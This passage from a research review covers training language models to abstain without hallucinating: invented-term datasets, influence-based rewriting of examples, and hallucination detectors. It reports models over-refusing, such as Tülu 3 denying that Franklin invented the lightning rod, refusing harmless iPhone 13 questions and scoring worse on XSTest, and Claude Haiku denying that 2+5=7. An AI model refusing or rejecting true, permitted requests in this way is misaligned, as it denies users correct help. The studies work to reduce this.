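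The mix of the two kinds of error also varies with the subject's popularity. For the least popular people in the data, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated ones. For the most popular, the figures were 34% and 14%. A team that collects its undefined examples from obscure subjects will therefore include almost no associated hallucinations, although these make up nearly three in ten errors about the most popular people. The invented paper attributed to Andrej Karpathy in the Claude experiments may be an associated hallucination.

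The experiment covered only fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, with one question template for each. With more varied wording, the states for unassociated hallucinations might form a looser cluster, and refusal might transfer less well even between these hallucinations. The fine-tuning used only small added adapters and a single pass through the data, so the 33% is not an upper limit on what training can achieve.

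### Training on invented terms

Invented terms are a convenient source of undefined examples because no model can have learned about them. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, used such terms to build the HypoTermInstruct dataset. They started with 909 invented terms and kept the 676 that they could not find through three search engines or in Dolma, a large collection of pretraining text. A typical question combines an invented term, such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology", with a real one. The target response explains the real term and says that the invented one does not seem to exist.

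The dataset has 31,487 responses written by three large models to 11,151 questions. For training, the researchers used one response for each of 8,961 questions. These replaced about 13% of the 68,856 examples in a general instruction set. Some of the new questions contain only real terms, so u was lower than 13%.

They compared the mixed set with the original one in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, each in a base version and a version already tuned to follow instructions. For each of the four models, they drew 100 random combinations of settings, such as learning rate and batch size, and trained on both datasets with each combination. This made 800 runs, or 400 matched pairs. The table shows the median difference within pairs, in percentage points.

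| Model | Invented terms | Factual precision of biographies | MMLU (general knowledge) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

The test questions about invented terms have the same form as the training questions, but their topics and terms don't appear in the training set. Biographies of real people differ more from the training questions, and on these the gains were below one point for every model. In biographies of the singer Liam Payne, an ordinary model and its counterpart trained on invented terms both wrongly called him an actor. The ordinary model went on to invent an acting career, while the other stopped. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel take this as evidence of a general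 skill, but they chose the example from the pair of models with the largest difference in score.

Part of Gemma's gain may come from mentioning the terms more often rather than from abstaining. A response fails the benchmark if it leaves out either term, and Gemma's responses on it became 42% to 49% longer after the training. On questions with only real terms, Gemma also ignored the terms entirely less often.

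The drawbacks were small. The drop in MMLU was statistically significant for two of the four models, and the drop in safety was significant only for the two base versions. Explicit statements that a real term was unknown increased by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Models still gave more substantive answers overall because they ignored real terms less often.

To explain the results, the researchers looked for an internal direction that separates real from invented terms. It was nearly at right angles to another direction that separates easy from hard questions, with an average cosine within about 0.02 of zero. They conclude that a model can learn to acknowledge uncertainty without losing knowledge. The small cosine is weak evidence for this, because two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional internal state typically have a cosine about 0.016 from zero. If the two directions are unrelated, that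 could also explain the poor transfer, because hard questions about real terms would not activate a signal for invented ones.

The experiment used only one proportion of new examples, so it cannot show whether a larger share would have helped Llama. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest that learning the new behavior required changes in many parts of Llama's network, while the changes in Gemma were mainly to the output of its attention layers. They base this on a comparison of the learned weights and did not test it by restricting which parts could change.

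### Learning a surface cue

A model can fit every undefined example in training without learning what makes them undefined. Consider two questions that differ in one missing fact:

- A tin of paint covers 12 square meters. How many tins do I need for a wall 4 meters high and 9 meters long?
- A tin of paint covers 12 square meters. How many tins do I need for a wall 4 meters high?

The first answer is three tins, and the second question needs an abstention because it gives no length. Suppose a training set has 500 pairs like this, so u is 50%. A model could learn to check whether it has every quantity it needs. It could also learn to abstain when a question contains fewer than three numbers, which gives the correct response to all 1,000 examples. Only new questions separate the two rules:

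| New question | Correct response | Response of the counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| A tin covers 12 square meters. How many tins do I need for a wall of 36 square meters? | Three tins | Abstains |
| A tin covers 12 square meters and costs $30. How many tins do I need for a wall 4 meters high? | Abstention | Answers |

The counting rule causes an over-refusal in the first case and a hallucination in the second. Adding questions like the two in the table would help, because the counting rule gets them wrong. Both rules fit the pairs at any share, so changing u would not help.

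Close pairs still leave fewer misleading cues than unrelated examples, because the two questions share their topic, style and vocabulary.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found a real case in Tülu 3, whose developers published its training data. In about 250 training examples, the response corrects a false premise about an invention, such as in a question asking when James Watt invented the airplane. When a user asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the model wrongly replied that he did not invent it. It had learned to reject questions of this form whether or not the premise was true.

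The full training set has about 940,000 examples, so these 250 make up less than 0.03% of it. We can learn very little about such a small group from the overall undefined share. The relevant share is the one among questions with the same form, nearly all of which presumably had false premises. Adding 250 questions about real inventors would lower that share to about half and barely change the overall share.

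Murray and colleagues tested this remedy by training models on different numbers of false and true invention questions. Removing false questions or adding true ones made the models reject fewer true facts. The models still rejected more than 90% of false claims in every run, so the true examples reduced over-refusal without greatly increasing hallucination. Jain and colleagues had similar success adding answerable questions about time to balance refusals of unanswerable ones.

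Other parts of the data also contributed to the models rejecting true facts. The false invention questions belong to a set of about 11,000 examples that teach the model to challenge users' premises. When the researchers replaced this whole set with only the invention questions, the models rejected fewer true facts overall.

A cue can be as narrow as a product name. Tülu 3's training data include several refusals to give confidential details about the iPhone 13, and the finished model refused a range of harmless questions about that phone. Closed models can have similar problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 2 + 5 = 7 in all 20 attempts when asked "Is 2+5=7?", but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Murray and colleagues did not trace this error to particular training examples.

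Tests that ask a single question may make the problem look worse than it is in ordinary use. Tülu 3 rejected fewer true facts when other exchanges came before an invention question, even if those exchanges were rejections of false claims. The lack of any earlier conversation seems to be part of what triggers the rejections.

### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting examples

If a few examples have a large effect on abstention, a developer could look for them and change only those. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, did this with influence functions, which estimate how a slight increase in one example's weight would change the trained model. For a training example z, the influence on a measure of behavior f is

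I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, which shows how the example affects the model's parameters. H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the total loss, and ∇f shows which changes to the parameters would increase f. The researchers defined f as the average log-probability per token of correct abstentions on 300 queries, most of them questions with no known answer or with false premises.

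They ranked the fine-tuning examples for four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and selected 2.5% from each end of the ranking. A request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a refusal as its target, had a high score. A question about whether two obscure pieces of music are similar had a low score, because its target response compares them confidently. The researchers then retrained each model after one of these changes:

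| Change to the selected examples | Effect on abstention |
|---|---|
| Delete them | Small and inconsistent |
| Double their weight | Small and inconsistent |
| Replace their responses with abstentions | Consistent increase |
| Replace their responses with answers | Consistent decrease |

Deleting or reweighting examples sometimes had the opposite effect from what the scores predicted, and trying other weights gave no clearer pattern. Rewriting the selected examples had a much larger effect than rewriting the same number of random ones.

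Rewriting may work better than deletion because models fall back on the labels of unfamiliar training examples. Relabeling an answered question removes the answer, as deletion does, but also adds an abstention. However, the experiment did not measure how many of the selected examples were unfamiliar.

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the change carried over to other reasons for abstaining. Gains were largest on questions with unknown answers and questions with false premises, the two kinds used to select the examples, and much smaller on subjective questions and questions with missing context. Rewriting random examples spread the gains relatively more to those other kinds. Many random examples are probably answerable, so training a model to abstain on them may make it refuse more in general.

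Choosing the examples that already look most undefined was less effective. The researchers selected a second group by how strongly the model's internal state indicated that a question was unanswerable. Rewriting the responses in this group as abstentions added little, probably because many were already abstentions. A developer may therefore gain more from finding undefined questions that have answers in the existing data than from adding more of the kind the model already refuses.

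Abstaining more often did not substantially reduce the model's precision or general ability. But the researchers also applied the method to refusals of harmful requests, and tested the result on XSTest, which uses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The score fell from 0.52 to 0.25 in the version that refused most. The method's effect was narrow for abstention, but it may not be for every kind of refusal.

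### Detectors and the share they learned

Some developers use a second model to check the first model's answers for unsupported statements. These detectors also learn how common errors are in their training data, and they can wrongly expect the same error rate in other data. Huang and Lane (2026) tested seven detection methods in *SHAM-Bench* on 6,461 responses from tasks such as question answering, summarization and translation.

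The problem is clearest in summarization, because the benchmark's three sets of summaries have very different proportions of hallucinated words. The table gives F1 scores for finding the hallucinated passages. The first two detectors are fine-tuned models named after their training data, and the third is a prompted general model.

| Detector | RAGTruth (3% of words hallucinated) | FaithBench (15%) | Zhou (47%) |
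|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.835 | 0.323 | 0.357 |
| PsiloQA | 0.053 | 0.225 | 0.547 |
| GPT-5-mini with reasoning | 0.541 | 0.387 | 0.514 |

Most summaries in RAGTruth's training set contain few hallucinated words, and the detector trained on it predicted similarly low rates on all three test sets. In PsiloQA's training data, 96% of examples contain a hallucination, and the detector trained on it marked far too much text as hallucinated where hallucinations were rare. These predicted rates are better evidence that the detectors reproduced their training distributions than the F1 scores are, because F1 depends partly on how common hallucinations are.

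Huang and Lane conclude that balancing the classes is not enough. They did not test this by training a detector on balanced data, but a single training share cannot match test sets in which 3%, 15% and 47% of the words are hallucinated. Adjusting the threshold for each set would correct for the different proportions, but the sets also contain different errors. Much of the Zhou set, for example, comes from systems older than today's large language models. Huang and Lane recommend training data that include enough rare types of error and reflect how often errors will occur in use.
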